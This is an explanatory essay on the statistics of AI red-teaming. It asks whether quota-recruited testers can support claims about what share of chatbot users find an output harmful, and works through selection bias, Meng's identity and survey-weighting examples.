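# Can demographically quota-sampled red teams support claims about how whole user populations perceive harm?

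## What a quota-recruited red team is and what is claimed from it

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose to find out how it fails. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Red teaming a chatbot mostly means talking to it. The members of the red team, called testers, type messages meant to draw out a slur, a stereotype or dangerous advice, and somebody decides whether the reply was bad.

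Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises, most of them at AI companies, and found three ways of putting a team together. Some organisers handpick specialists in fields like national security or medicine, some recruit a crowd from an online work platform or a live event, and others use language models as the attackers. Demographic quotas apply to crowd recruitment, since organisers choose specialists for their expertise rather than for traits such as age.

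Red teaming involves an attacker, who writes the provoking conversation, and a rater, who reads it and judges the reply. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at the AI developer Anthropic in which one person did both jobs. After each turn the attacker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end the attacker scored the attack's success from 0 to 4. Attackers were therefore partly grading their own effort. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had two other people rate each finished conversation. The distinction between the two roles matters for any claim about the public, because attackers determine which outputs are judged, while raters determine what share of people call them harmful.

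For some harms, it matters little who the rater is. If a model gives out a recipe for explosives, a chemist can say whether it would work. Insults and stereotypes can't be checked this way. Ganguli and colleagues chose not to define "harmful" for their testers because they considered the concept complex and subjective. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) go further, arguing that people who fully understand a question can still answer it differently, and that in such cases there is no correct label. The evaluator then has a distribution of opinions that depends on who was asked.

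### Why evaluators turned to quotas

Early red teams drew on a narrow range of people. Few red-teaming reports give the make-up of the team, but Weidinger and colleagues found that in those that do, most testers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and men often outnumbered women. This limits the attacks as well as the ratings, because attackers work from what they know. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports on attackers who belonged to the stereotyped group. They based their prompts on discrimination they had experienced or heard of and on situations they worried about in daily life, which an outsider would have had to guess at.

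The second problem was that evaluators often give each conversation to a few raters and keep only the majority's answer. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the raters, and all its members see an insult that everyone else misses. With three random raters per conversation, group members form the majority about 3 times in 100. In the other 97, the majority vote records the output as harmless and discards the answer of any group member who saw the insult.

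Quotas address the first problem directly but the second only in part. If the evaluator doubles the group's share to a fifth of the raters, its members still form the majority in only about 10 conversations out of 100. Fleisig and colleagues write that "diverse recruitment is not enough". To learn what a minority thinks, an evaluator has to recruit its members and report their answers separately, or at least keep the individual ratings.

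Both motives concern finding failures that a narrow team would miss, which doesn't require the team to be representative of the public. The claim about the public is an addition, and supporting it requires more of the same recruits.

### How quota sampling works

In quota sampling, the organiser divides the population into groups, called quota cells, sets a target number for each, and recruits whoever is available until every target is full. Suppose an evaluator wants 300 testers and sorts people by two gender categories and three age bands, which makes six cells. The population shares below are invented.

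| Quota cell | Share of adults | Proportional quota | Equal quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–29 | 10% | 30 | 50 |
| Men 18–29 | 10% | 30 | 50 |
| Women 30–49 | 17% | 51 | 50 |
| Men 30–49 | 16% | 48 | 50 |
| Women 50 and over | 25% | 75 | 50 |
| Men 50 and over | 22% | 66 | 50 |

Under the proportional quota, the evaluator accepts the first 30 women under 30 who volunteer and turns away any others. The quota sets the number of people in each cell, but who they are depends on who volunteers first.

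Proportional quotas copy the shares in a census or similar source, so that the team's make-up matches the population's on the chosen traits. The human survey in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), a related kind of study, matched about 500 respondents per task to the national distributions of traits such as age and gender in the United States or Germany.

Equal quotas put the same number of people in every cell so that groups can be compared. Under a proportional quota, a group that makes up 2 percent of adults would get six places out of 300, too few to say anything about the group. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a collection of roughly 40,000 toxicity ratings by 828 people, similarly takes half its ratings from members of the group that a post is about and half from outsiders. It covers eight groups, chosen partly because the recruitment platform had plenty of members from each. Equal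 quotas can also go unfilled. The STAR recruiters wanted an even spread over gender and ethnicity but fell short on non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men.

When quotas are equal, the team's overall average no longer represents the population. Suppose 60 percent of testers under 30 call an output harmful, and 30 percent of older testers do. The overall figure would be 36 percent for a proportional team but 40 percent for an equal-quota team, because people under 30 are a third of the equal-quota team and only a fifth of adults. Weighting can correct this particular distortion if the evaluator knows the true population shares.

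A probability sample differs from both because every member of the population has a known, positive chance of selection, which is the standard definition given by Bailey and Brick (2024) in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*. If a company with a million user accounts drew 300 of them by lottery, each account would have 3 chances in 10,000. Because the company knows these chances, it can work out how far the result is likely to be from the true figure for all accounts. If all 300 people answered and 36 percent of them called the output harmful, the usual 95 percent margin would be a little over five points either way. Anyone can run the same formula on a quota sample, but the formula depends on a lottery that never took place. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov (2025), in *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art*, write that for samples of this kind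 "no selection probabilities exist".

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed themselves up for paid online surveys or tasks. *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013), written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, uses the term for any online panel not recruited by probability sampling. Panel companies recruit people online by offering money or rewards, then ask for personal details, which are later used to fill quotas. Panels and quotas are easy to confuse because they are often used together. A quota is a rule for selecting testers from the panel, so even a perfectly filled quota contains only people who joined the panel.

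### From testers to users

The claim that this report examines takes three steps to reach.

1. These testers judged the output harmful.
2. People like them would judge it harmful.
3. Users in general would judge it harmful.

Suppose 18 of the 30 women under 30 on the proportional team called the output harmful. The first step is to report those 18 answers, which leaves little to dispute unless testers lied about who they are. In the second step, the evaluator infers that about 60 percent of all women under 30 would agree. This holds if the women who volunteered judge the output as those who didn't volunteer would have. In the third step, the evaluator combines the cells and concludes that 36 percent of users find the output harmful. This requires the second step to hold for every cell, and each cell to be weighted by its share of users. Census shares describe residents, many of whom may never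 use the chatbot. If half of its users are under 30, the same answers give 45 percent.

The dispute is over the second and third steps. It can be hard to see in a finished study because the move between them often happens inside a statistical model. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 chatbots. They measured preference, not harm, but reasoned in the same way. They filled 22 demographic groups with roughly balanced numbers, weighted the answers to census data, and estimated a 95.6 percent probability that one model was the best. All three work for Prolific, the company whose panel supplied the participants. They criticise an older ranking, Chatbot Arena, for relying on self-selected users, but Prolific's members also chose to join, and the quotas affected which of them took part.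 The 95.6 percent accounts for chance variation among the answers but not for the possibility that people who join Prolific like different chatbots from people who don't.

A simulation in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on the second step. In the simulated population, half the people readily see offence in a tweet and half do not, but the rater pool had twice as many of the less sensitive kind. This pool labelled too few tweets offensive. Duplicating the sensitive raters' ratings until the two groups balanced brought the share of offensive labels close to that of a representative pool, so simple arithmetic can repair the third step. But the second step was true by construction, because the researchers had made every sensitive rater judge like every sensitive person in the population. A real evaluator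 balances age and gender, and has to assume that this also balances sensitivity to insult.

Supporters of quotas have a decent practical case. Quotas are cheap and quick, they need no list of users to draw from, and a team with fixed numbers of young and old, men and women, is a better guide than a team of whoever happened to turn up. Random sampling has also become less reliable. Bailey, in his half of the paper with Brick, points out that prominent US political polls that contact people at random now often get responses from 1 or 2 percent of them, and are hardly random samples either.

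The objection to quota sampling is that matching people on demographics does not make them typical in anything else. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman examined an Italian sample whose designers had matched it to the country on seven averages. Baker and colleagues quote his finding that the seven agreed well but that agreement on other characteristics was "often poor".

Something similar seems to have happened in POPQUORN, a set of offensiveness ratings described in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025). Its 262 raters came from a quota-sampled pool meant to be broadly representative of the United States. The share who were white, 75 percent, was close to the 75.8 percent in the census figures that Ganguli and colleagues cite. But about two thirds of those with a recorded education level were college-educated, while in the same census figures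 only 32.9 percent of people had at least a college degree. (The gap is smaller if POPQUORN counts people who left college without a degree.) The crowd Anthropic recruited without quotas in 2022 was also about two thirds college-educated.

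## Stating the claim: which people, and what kind of finding

Having too many graduates on a red team undermines some findings but not others, depending on what the evaluator wants to conclude. The claim "users find this harmful" is too vague to tell whether it would be affected. It could mean that a few users object or that most do, and "users" could mean everyone with an account or only those who opened the chatbot last week. Before a sample can support the claim, the evaluator has to make it specific, for instance "36 percent of US adults who used this chatbot in June would call this reply harmful if they saw it".

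### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | Does it need a representative sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some women under 30 find this reply harmful | No |
| Difference | People under 30 object to it more often than older people | Within each group, unless the error is the same in both |
| Ranking | Model A offends more people than model B | Less than a percentage does, if groups agree on which model is worse |
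| Prevalence | 36 percent of users find this reply harmful | Yes |
| Exposure | Users meet a reply they find harmful once in 200 conversations | Yes, of conversations as well as people |

One sincere objection proves an existence claim, no matter how the evaluator found the person who made it. Sampling only affects the odds of finding her. Suppose 5 percent of a group would object to a reply. Each randomly drawn member has a 95 percent chance of not objecting, so the chance that at least one of 30 members objects is

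1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79.

A quota cell of 30 therefore misses the objection about one time in five. The evaluator needs 59 members in the cell for a 95 percent chance of hearing it. An unrepresentative team of 11 is enough if the evaluator looks for people who have often been the target of this sort of insult and a quarter of them would object.

If nobody in the cell of 30 objects, the evaluator could conclude, at the usual 95 percent confidence, only that no more than about 9.5 percent of the group would object, and even that assumes the testers were chosen at random. The evidence is weaker with volunteers. If would-be objectors are half as likely as other people to sign up, they make up 2.6 percent of the volunteers instead of 5 percent. A cell of 30 then has only a 54 percent chance of including one, and it takes 116 testers to raise that chance to 95 percent. If objectors never sign up to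 read insults for money, no number of testers is enough. The evaluator therefore needs a representative sample to claim that nobody in the group minds, though not to claim that somebody does.

The objection has to be sincere. If only one tester in 30 objects, that tester may have misread the question or clicked at random, so it helps to ask testers for their reasons, as Weidinger and colleagues did with every rating.

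A difference claim doesn't depend on the relative size of the groups on the team, but it does depend on who volunteered within each group. Suppose again that 60 percent of people under 30 would object to a reply, and 30 percent of older people. If the rate among volunteers is 10 points lower in both groups, the evaluator measures 50 and 20 percent, and the gap is still 30 points. But we have no particular reason to expect the errors to be equal. A 70-year-old who does paid tasks online is probably less typical of her age group than a 25-year-old who does them. If the rate is 10 points lower only among the older volunteers, the measured gap grows to 40 points.

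Claims about which of two models is worse have some protection against an unrepresentative sample, because the same people can judge both models. A tester who is hard to offend gives both low harm scores, so the ranking doesn't change. The ranking can still flip when groups disagree about which model is worse. Suppose model A offends 60 percent of people under 30 and 30 percent of everyone else, while model B offends 40 percent of both groups. If a fifth of adults are under 30, B offends more adults, by 40 percent to 36. If half of a chatbot's users are under 30, A offends more users, by 45 percent to 40.

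A prevalence claim has no such protection, since any difference in how testers and users judge the reply can bias the percentage. An exposure claim requires everything a prevalence claim does, plus a fair sample of what people talk about with the chatbot. Red teams instead collect conversations in which testers deliberately provoke it. Half of all users might find a reply harmful, but if it appears only after twenty minutes of determined provocation, their exposure to it would be close to zero.

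### Which population

Prevalence and exposure claims need a named population, and there are at least five candidates.

All adults are the right population to sample when the claim is about the public. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked about 1,500 people in Switzerland, in each of two survey waves, which uses of AI they would accept. They set quotas for age, gender and language region to match the adult population. People who never use AI have a stake in that question, so leaving them out would have been a mistake. But that population is too broad for claims about users. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people from a randomly recruited panel, found that about half of US adults don't use chatbots.

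Account holders are the easiest population to sample, because the company has a list of them. But the list doesn't match the people who use the product, because one person may have two accounts, a family may share one, some people chat without signing in, and many accounts are inactive.

Counting only active users excludes idle accounts but requires a definition of "active". Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that 49 percent of adults ever used a chatbot as of February 2026. *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026), from Edison Research at SSRS, reports that a random-panel survey that same month found 52 percent had used one in the past week. Weekly users can't outnumber people who ever use a chatbot, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because many of the people in the Pew figure use chatbots less than weekly. The two pollsters were probably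 counting different things. Edison's weekly figure was 65 percent by May.

An evaluator can also weight users by the time they spend. This suits claims about exposure, because someone who chats all day sees more replies than someone who asks one question a month. Weighting by time also changes the makeup of the user population. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50 percent of men and 47 percent of women used chatbots, but 27 percent of men and only 20 percent of women used them daily. If there are as many men as women, men are about 52 percent of users and 57 percent of daily users. The group of heavy users is also changing fast. Edelman (2026) reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August.

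The last candidate is people who are affected by a chatbot but never use it. If a model writes a demeaning joke about the elderly and a user posts it online, most of the people it demeans are not users. By Gottfried and colleagues' figures, 77 percent of Americans aged 65 and over don't use chatbots, so even a perfect sample of users would contain few of them.

### How AI users differ from the public

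The table below shows how far census quotas differ from the right proportions if the claim is about users. The population shares come from the invented example in the previous section, with the over-50s split into two groups. Gottfried and colleagues found the rates of use.

| Age | Share of adults | Use chatbots | Share of users | Census quota out of 300 | User quota out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
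| 18–29 | 20% | 66% | 27% | 60 | 81 |
| 30–49 | 33% | 61% | 41% | 99 | 124 |
| 50–64 | 24% | 42% | 21% | 72 | 62 |
| 65 and over | 23% | 23% | 11% | 69 | 33 |

The census quota gives people over 65 more than twice the places they should have. How much this matters depends on how differently the age groups judge. With the same 60 and 30 percent as before, the overall figure is 36 percent under the census quota and 38 percent under the user quota, a difference few evaluators would worry about. The error gets large when the users differ a lot from the census population and the age groups also differ a lot in their judgments, as with the chatbot that had half its users under 30, where the figure was 45 percent.

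Users differ from the public at least as much in education. In June 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 29.6 percent of people who hadn't finished high school said yes, compared with 46.1 percent of those with a high school diploma, 55.8 percent with some college and 74.9 percent with a bachelor's degree. Household use is a loose measure of personal use, but polls summarised in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) also found that use rises with each level of education.

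These figures suggest that the graduate-heavy red teams are slightly more representative of users than they first appear. If about a third of adults have a degree, and 75 percent of graduates use AI compared with 57 percent of all adults, then graduates are roughly 43 percent of users. A red team that is two thirds graduates still has too many, but cutting their share to the census figure of a third would leave too few.

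Use also varies with work. In May 2026, 49 percent of adults without a job were weekly users, compared with 65 percent of all adults, according to Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that use at work was highest among managers and professionals, especially in business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services. (Their respondents came from an opt-in panel filled to demographic targets, though the mix of occupations was close to that in the government's own survey.) They also found that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use AI for their jobs. Occupation helps predict who is a user, but it is a poor substitute for asking people whether they use the chatbot.

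An evaluator can easily ask recruits whether they use the chatbot, but when she asks affects who ends up in the sample. If she recruits adults to census quotas and then keeps only those who use the chatbot, the sample roughly matches the demographics of the user population. If she screens for users first and then fills census quotas with them, she gets the 69 people over 65 instead of the correct 33. Recruiting first is better, but it still assumes that panel members take up AI at the same rate as other people of their age and sex, which is doubtful for people who do paid tasks online. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026) describes a study that used that order with 1,000 people from Prolific, matched to the census on sex, age and region. The company acknowledges that such a panel consists of people comfortable enough online to take paid surveys, but still gives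 its figures a margin of error of about 3 points.

### A survey weighted to AI users

Zou (2026) made the choice of population explicit in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 Americans in June 2026 about which AI assistants they use and trust. Although the survey was not about harm, an evaluator faces the same problem of choosing a population.

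Everyone in the sample had used an assistant in the past month. Zou argues that the usual next step, weighting the answers until the sample matches all adults on traits such as age and education, would make the results worse. Older and less educated people are scarce among AI users, so a sample of users should contain few of them. Weighting to all adults would count those few several times over to make up for people who don't use AI, whom the survey wasn't meant to describe.

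Zou instead estimated the makeup of the AI user population, using the same multiplication as in the table above but with age and education combined. Census data gave the number of adults in each combination, such as graduates in their thirties. Pew had published rates of AI use by age and by education, but not for combinations of the two, so Zou fitted rates for the combinations that reproduced both sets of figures. Zou then multiplied the number of adults by these rates to estimate the number of users in each combination, and weighted the respondents to match. A second version also adjusted for industry, using rates of AI use from Bick and colleagues' survey.

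With these weights, ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58 percent of users and Google's Gemini of 25 percent. When Zou weighted the same answers to represent all adults, ChatGPT fell to 52 percent and Gemini rose to 31. The order stayed the same, as one would expect with such a wide gap. The share worried about how companies use their data, perhaps the survey's closest measure of a harm judgment, fell only slightly, from 80 percent to 78. The all-adult weights also counted some respondents so heavily that the 1,999 answers were only as precise as about 620 from a simple random sample, compared with about 1,800 under the AI-user weights.

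Even "AI users" may be too broad a group for a claim about one product. In Zou's data, the average age was 33 for people who mainly used Anthropic's Claude, 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini, so a developer can't assume that another company's users represent its own.

Zou's target population is estimated from 2025 usage rates, which quickly went out of date. According to the appendix to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), ChatGPT use rose from 10 to 19 percent in a year among people over 65, but only from 58 to 61 percent among people under 30. Pew changed the question slightly between the two surveys. Zou's target therefore probably includes too few older users.

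The other weakness, which is more serious for anyone who wants to copy the method, is that all the respondents came from Prolific. They are AI users who also joined an opt-in panel, and weighting on age and education doesn't change that. In the May poll by Edison Research at SSRS, 65 percent of adults had used AI that week and 42 percent had heard of Claude, according to PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026). Even if everyone who had heard of Claude was a weekly AI user, only about 65 percent of weekly users would have heard of it. In Zou's weighted sample the figure was 79 percent. This isn't proof, because awareness of Claude was rising fast that spring and the two surveys may have asked about it differently, but it suggests that Prolific's AI users know more about AI than other users of the same age and education. Zou's sample has a better claim to represent AI users than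 a census-matched one would, but Zou overstates this by calling it "representative".

### Whose judgment should count

Some people would object to judging harm by counting users. If a reply repeats a slur against disabled people, it is hard to see why everyone else's opinion should settle whether it is harmful. Weidinger and colleagues take roughly this view. They treat lived experience as expertise, comparable to the training of the medical professionals who rated their medical conversations, and argue that affected communities give a "more legitimate signal" about offence against their own group. In their scheme, two members of the attacked group rate each such conversation. If their ratings differ by at least two points on a four-point scale, a third member reads their reasons and gives another rating.

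The argument is good, but it concerns authority, meaning whose answer should decide what the developer does. Prevalence is how many people would give each answer. Suppose disabled people are 2 percent of a chatbot's users, all of them find the reply harmful, and nobody else does. The developer can correctly conclude that 2 percent of users find the reply harmful and still remove it. It would be equally mistaken to treat the 2 percent as proof that the reply is fine or to report the group's unanimous view as what users in general think.

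Giving the group authority also doesn't remove the sampling problem. The target population is now smaller than all users, but the evaluator still has to ask whether the disabled people on the team judge as other disabled people would. How much that matters depends on why their judgment counts. A few well-informed members may be enough if it counts because they know things outsiders don't, such as that an innocent-looking phrase is an old insult. One chemist is likewise enough to assess a recipe for explosives. But if their judgment counts because they are the ones who get hurt, each member of the group has an equal claim to be heard, and two or three who happened to sign up can't speak for the rest. Weidinger and colleagues appeal to both expertise and legitimacy, but their design fits the appeal to expertise better because it has so few raters per conversation.

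Members of a group also disagree with each other, sometimes about jokes and words they use among themselves. A developer who gives the group the final decision still needs a rule for when its members disagree, and that rule determines which claim the red team has to support. If the developer reviews any reply that a member of the targeted group objects to, an existence claim is enough, and a quota-recruited team can supply one. Removing any reply that most of the group finds harmful requires a prevalence claim about the group, and a small group is usually harder to sample well than users as a whole.

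## Recruiting to quotas: what it fixes and what it assumes

A quota sample can support a prevalence claim about all users or one group of them if two conditions hold, but the evaluator can check only one of these conditions.

### The two conditions

Suppose W is a quota cell's share of all users, and p is the share of people in that cell who would flag an output as harmful. The share of all users who would flag it is the sum of W × p over every cell. The evaluator estimates this sum by putting her team's figures in place of the true ones. Her estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if she repeated the recruitment many times, when

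- each cell has the right share of the team, or the right weight afterwards, and
- the people recruited in each cell flag the output at the same rate, on average, as everyone else in that cell.

She can check the shares against a census or usage figures. The other condition holds if selection is ignorable, which statisticians write as

P(selected | cell, judgment) = P(selected | cell).

Quotas correct for young women being more or less likely to join the team than older men. But the method also requires that, among women under 30, those who would flag the output are exactly as likely to join as those who wouldn't. Suppose 60 percent of women under 30 would flag the output, and they are half as likely to join as the other 40 percent. Then 30 of them join for every 40 of the others, so only about 43 percent of the women under 30 on the team would flag it, even if the recruiter fills every place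 in that group's quota.

Bailey, in *Modern Polling* (2024), says that quota sampling and weighting rest on this same assumption, and he describes two ways it can fail. First, a trait such as trust in strangers can affect both whether people take part and what they answer. Second, the opinion or condition being measured can itself keep people away. He cites a British health study that tracked down its non-respondents and found them 59 percent more likely than respondents to be in poor health. Both problems seem likely for red teams. People who enjoy playing with chatbots may volunteer more often and also shrug off bad replies, while people who find slurs most upsetting have good reason to avoid a job reading them. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) discusses the assumption in its general form and calls meeting it "a very rare occurrence in practice".

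Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues give the fullest account of the assumptions quota polling relies on, in *An assessment of the causes of the errors*, which examines why British polls got the 2015 general election wrong. The central assumption, which they call representative sampling, is that selection is ignorable given all the variables the pollster uses for weighting. Their example is a poll whose respondents are more educated than other people of the same age, sex, region and past vote. If education affects voting within those groups, the poll is biased.

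An election poll also has to predict who will turn out and assume that people will vote as they said they would. Similarly, a red team's evaluator has to know who uses the chatbot and assume that people who flag a reply when paid to look for harm would also mind it in ordinary use. Even a perfect sample wouldn't make that assumption any safer.

Sturgis and colleagues call these assumptions "stringent" and add that under quota sampling some members of the population probably have no chance of being selected.

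### Quotas on separate traits

Recruiters can't set a target for every combination of traits. Three age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups, four levels of education and four regions make 480 combinations, and most red teams have fewer testers than that. So recruiters often set a separate target for each trait, such as 200 women and 100 people under 30, and don't control how the traits combine.

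| Group | Places if the team mirrored users | Testers recruited | Would flag the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 50 | 90 | 70% |
| Men under 30 | 50 | 10 | 30% |
| Women 30 and over | 150 | 110 | 30% |
| Men 30 and over | 150 | 190 | 30% |

The recruited team meets both targets, but it has nearly twice as many young women as it should. Its responses give an estimate that 39 percent of users would flag the output, when the true figure is 35 percent. In this example, selection is ignorable within each of the four groups, so the whole error comes from not controlling the combinations of age and gender.

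As Sturgis and colleagues explain, matching the separate totals is enough if the effects of the traits simply add up. Suppose being a woman raised the chance of flagging by 10 points at every age, and being under 30 raised it by 20 points for both genders. Then only the total numbers of women and of young people would matter, and the quotas fix both. The estimate goes wrong when a combination of traits has an effect of its own. This is a real risk with harm judgments because an insult can target young women in particular, or older men of one ethnic group.

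The evaluator can fix this by setting quotas for combinations of the few traits she expects to interact. But she then needs each combination's share of users, and such figures are scarce. Zou had to estimate them even for age and education.

### An invented example with 400 testers

Suppose an evaluator's 400 testers match a chatbot's 10 million users exactly on every combination of age, gender and ethnicity. But within each combination, 70 percent of the testers use AI frequently, compared with 40 percent of the users. When shown a certain conversation, 20 percent of frequent users and 50 percent of occasional users flag it as harmful.

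- Testers: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 29%
- Users: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 38%

The red team is nine points too low, and nothing in its demographics would warn the evaluator. Breaking the results down by cell wouldn't help either, since every cell reports 29 percent. Selection isn't ignorable: 116 testers flag the conversation, out of 3.8 million users who would, and 284 don't, out of 6.2 million who wouldn't. A user who would flag it is therefore only two thirds as likely to be on the team as one who wouldn't. (Weighting would repair this example if the evaluator had asked testers how often they use AI and knew the true figure for users.)

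If she treats the team as a random sample, the textbook 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / 400) ≈ 0.044.

She would report a range of 24.6 to 33.4 percent (29 percent, plus or minus 4.4 points), and the true figure is well outside it.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of any sample average:

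error = data defect correlation × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation.

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and the standard deviation measures how much people's judgments vary. The data defect correlation is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and giving a certain judgment. It is negative in the example because people who would flag the conversation are less likely to be testers.

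The derivation is short. Give every user two numbers. R is 1 if the user is on the team and 0 otherwise, and G is 1 if the user would flag the conversation and 0 otherwise. The average of R over all users is f. The average of R × G is the share of users who are on the team and would also flag the conversation, so dividing it by f gives the team's flagging rate. Subtracting the true rate gives

error = average(R × G)/f − average(G) = [average(R × G) − f × average(G)]/f.

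The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f), which completes Meng's identity. No step assumes anything about how people joined the sample, so the identity applies equally to random samples and groups of volunteers. It does require that the recorded answers are what people really think.

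In the example, f is 400 out of 10 million, or 0.00004, which makes √((1 − f)/f) about 158. The standard deviation is √(0.38 × 0.62), or about 0.485. An error of −0.09 therefore needs a correlation of

−0.09 / (158 × 0.485) ≈ −0.0012.

Most researchers would treat a correlation that small as zero. It matters here because the sample is such a small fraction of the population that the identity multiplies the correlation by 158.

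Random selection avoids this because it makes the correlation zero on average, with chance variation of about 1/√N, where N is the population size (about 0.0003 for 10 million users). The multiplier grows with the population, but under random selection the correlation shrinks to compensate. With volunteers, nothing makes the correlation shrink. Meng shows that if it stays the same, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population.

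The error can also be expressed as an effective sample size. A random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.485/√n, which is 0.09 when n is about 29. The 400 testers therefore estimate the share of users who would flag the conversation about as accurately as 29 randomly drawn users would. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) contrasts this kind of effective sample size with the more common one, which reflects only the precision lost to uneven weights. Zou's figures of 1,800 and 620 were of the common kind, so they leave out any error from who joined Prolific.

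### The 2016 election

An evaluator can't calculate the data defect correlation from her own results, because everyone on the team has R = 1 and she has no data on people with R = 0. Pollsters can calculate it after an election by comparing their estimate with the vote count.

Meng did this for the 2016 US presidential election with a survey of 64,600 people. Most came from the opt-in panel of the polling company YouGov, and the organisers had matched the sample to the adult population. Among respondents confirmed to have voted, the state-by-state correlations centred on zero for supporting Hillary Clinton and close to −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump. Conventional 95 percent intervals for Trump's vote share contained the true figure in only three of 51 places (the states and Washington, DC), and the misses were generally worse in states with more voters. The intervals for Clinton's share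 contained the true figure in only 26 places.

Meng illustrated the effect of a correlation of −0.005 by imagining all the late polls pooled into one sample of 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. That correlation would arise if 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters and 1.05 percent of everyone else responded. In a tied race, the pooled poll would put Trump at 47.5 percent. It would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 voters, with a margin of error of about 5 points, while the textbook formula would give 0.06 points.

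*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the exercise for 2024 with the same survey series. The organisers had again matched the sample to US adults on traits such as gender and race. Among confirmed voters, the correlation for Trump was −0.0030, smaller than in 2016 but in the same direction. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were only as informative as about 19 randomly drawn people, and the 85 in Vermont as informative as 12. These figures describe the matched sample before weighting, so a finished poll could be more accurate, but a red team that reports raw percentages from a quota sample is in much the same position as the unweighted sample.

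Chooi also used the correlations from 2016 to correct the 2024 estimates of Trump's vote, which cut the typical error from 13 points to 5. Evaluators can't use this method because there is never an official count of how many users find a reply harmful. Without one, they have no past correlation to start from and can't check whether the correction worked.

### Why a larger team has the same bias

Recruiting more testers in the same way doesn't reduce the error. If the evaluator recruits 4,000 testers instead of 400, the term √((1 − f)/f) in Meng's identity falls from 158 to 50, but 70 percent of the testers are still frequent users and the team still reports 29 percent. The correlation strengthens from −0.0012 to −0.0037, which exactly cancels the fall in the other term.

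Meanwhile the textbook margin shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.4, so the evaluator becomes more confident in the wrong figure. Meng warns that more data increases this kind of false confidence. With 100 testers, her interval would include the true 38 percent a little under half the time. With 400 testers, it would include it about 3 times in 100, and with 4,000, almost never.

Extra testers reduce the bias only if they differ from those who came first. *Modern Polling* gives the example of a class of 50 in which half the students know the answer to a question. The first five to raise their hands will probably do better than the class as a whole. The first 15 will be more like the whole class, and if all 50 answer, the bias disappears. Even a red team of a few thousand is too small a share of a population of 10 million to reduce the bias this way. The evaluator would do better to spend the money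 on recruiting people who don't volunteer at once. For online polls, Sturgis and colleagues suggest longer recruitment periods, more reminders and higher payments for groups that are hard to reach.

The effective size of 29 applies only to estimating the percentage of users who would flag the conversation. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, make this objection to Meng's framework in defence of their own survey, which collected about 250,000 answers a week about COVID-19 from US Facebook users. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) had calculated that, for estimating the national vaccination rate, a week of these answers was equivalent to a random sample of at most 20 people. Reinhart and Tibshirani replied that the survey's purpose was to detect changes and compare places. They found that, on one of the survey's worst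 days, ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people.

I find no reason to doubt the arithmetic, but the survey's ranking succeeded only because its bias was similar enough from state to state.

Similarly, if a red-team evaluator wants to know which of two models is worse, and frequent and occasional users agree on the answer, her 400 testers may be worth far more than 29.

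### Why the usual margin of error doesn't apply

The textbook margin of error describes how much results would vary across repeated random samples. Those results scatter around the true figure, so their spread also shows how far off any one of them is likely to be. Results from quota samples scatter around whatever figure the recruitment method tends to produce, which may differ from the true one. In the example, repeated teams of 400 would each report something close to 29 percent, and their agreement would look like confirmation that the figure is correct.

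British pollsters usually quote a margin of error of 3 points. According to Sturgis and colleagues, this comes from treating a quota sample of 1,000 "as if" it were a simple random sample. They propose instead estimating the variation by drawing many new samples from the poll's own respondents, refilling the quotas and recalculating the weights each time. For most of the 2015 polls, the main parties' shares varied less between these samples than the textbook formula implies, mainly because pollsters had weighted by past vote or party. But Sturgis and colleagues warn that the method measures only variation between samples, and would miss a bias that all the samples share.

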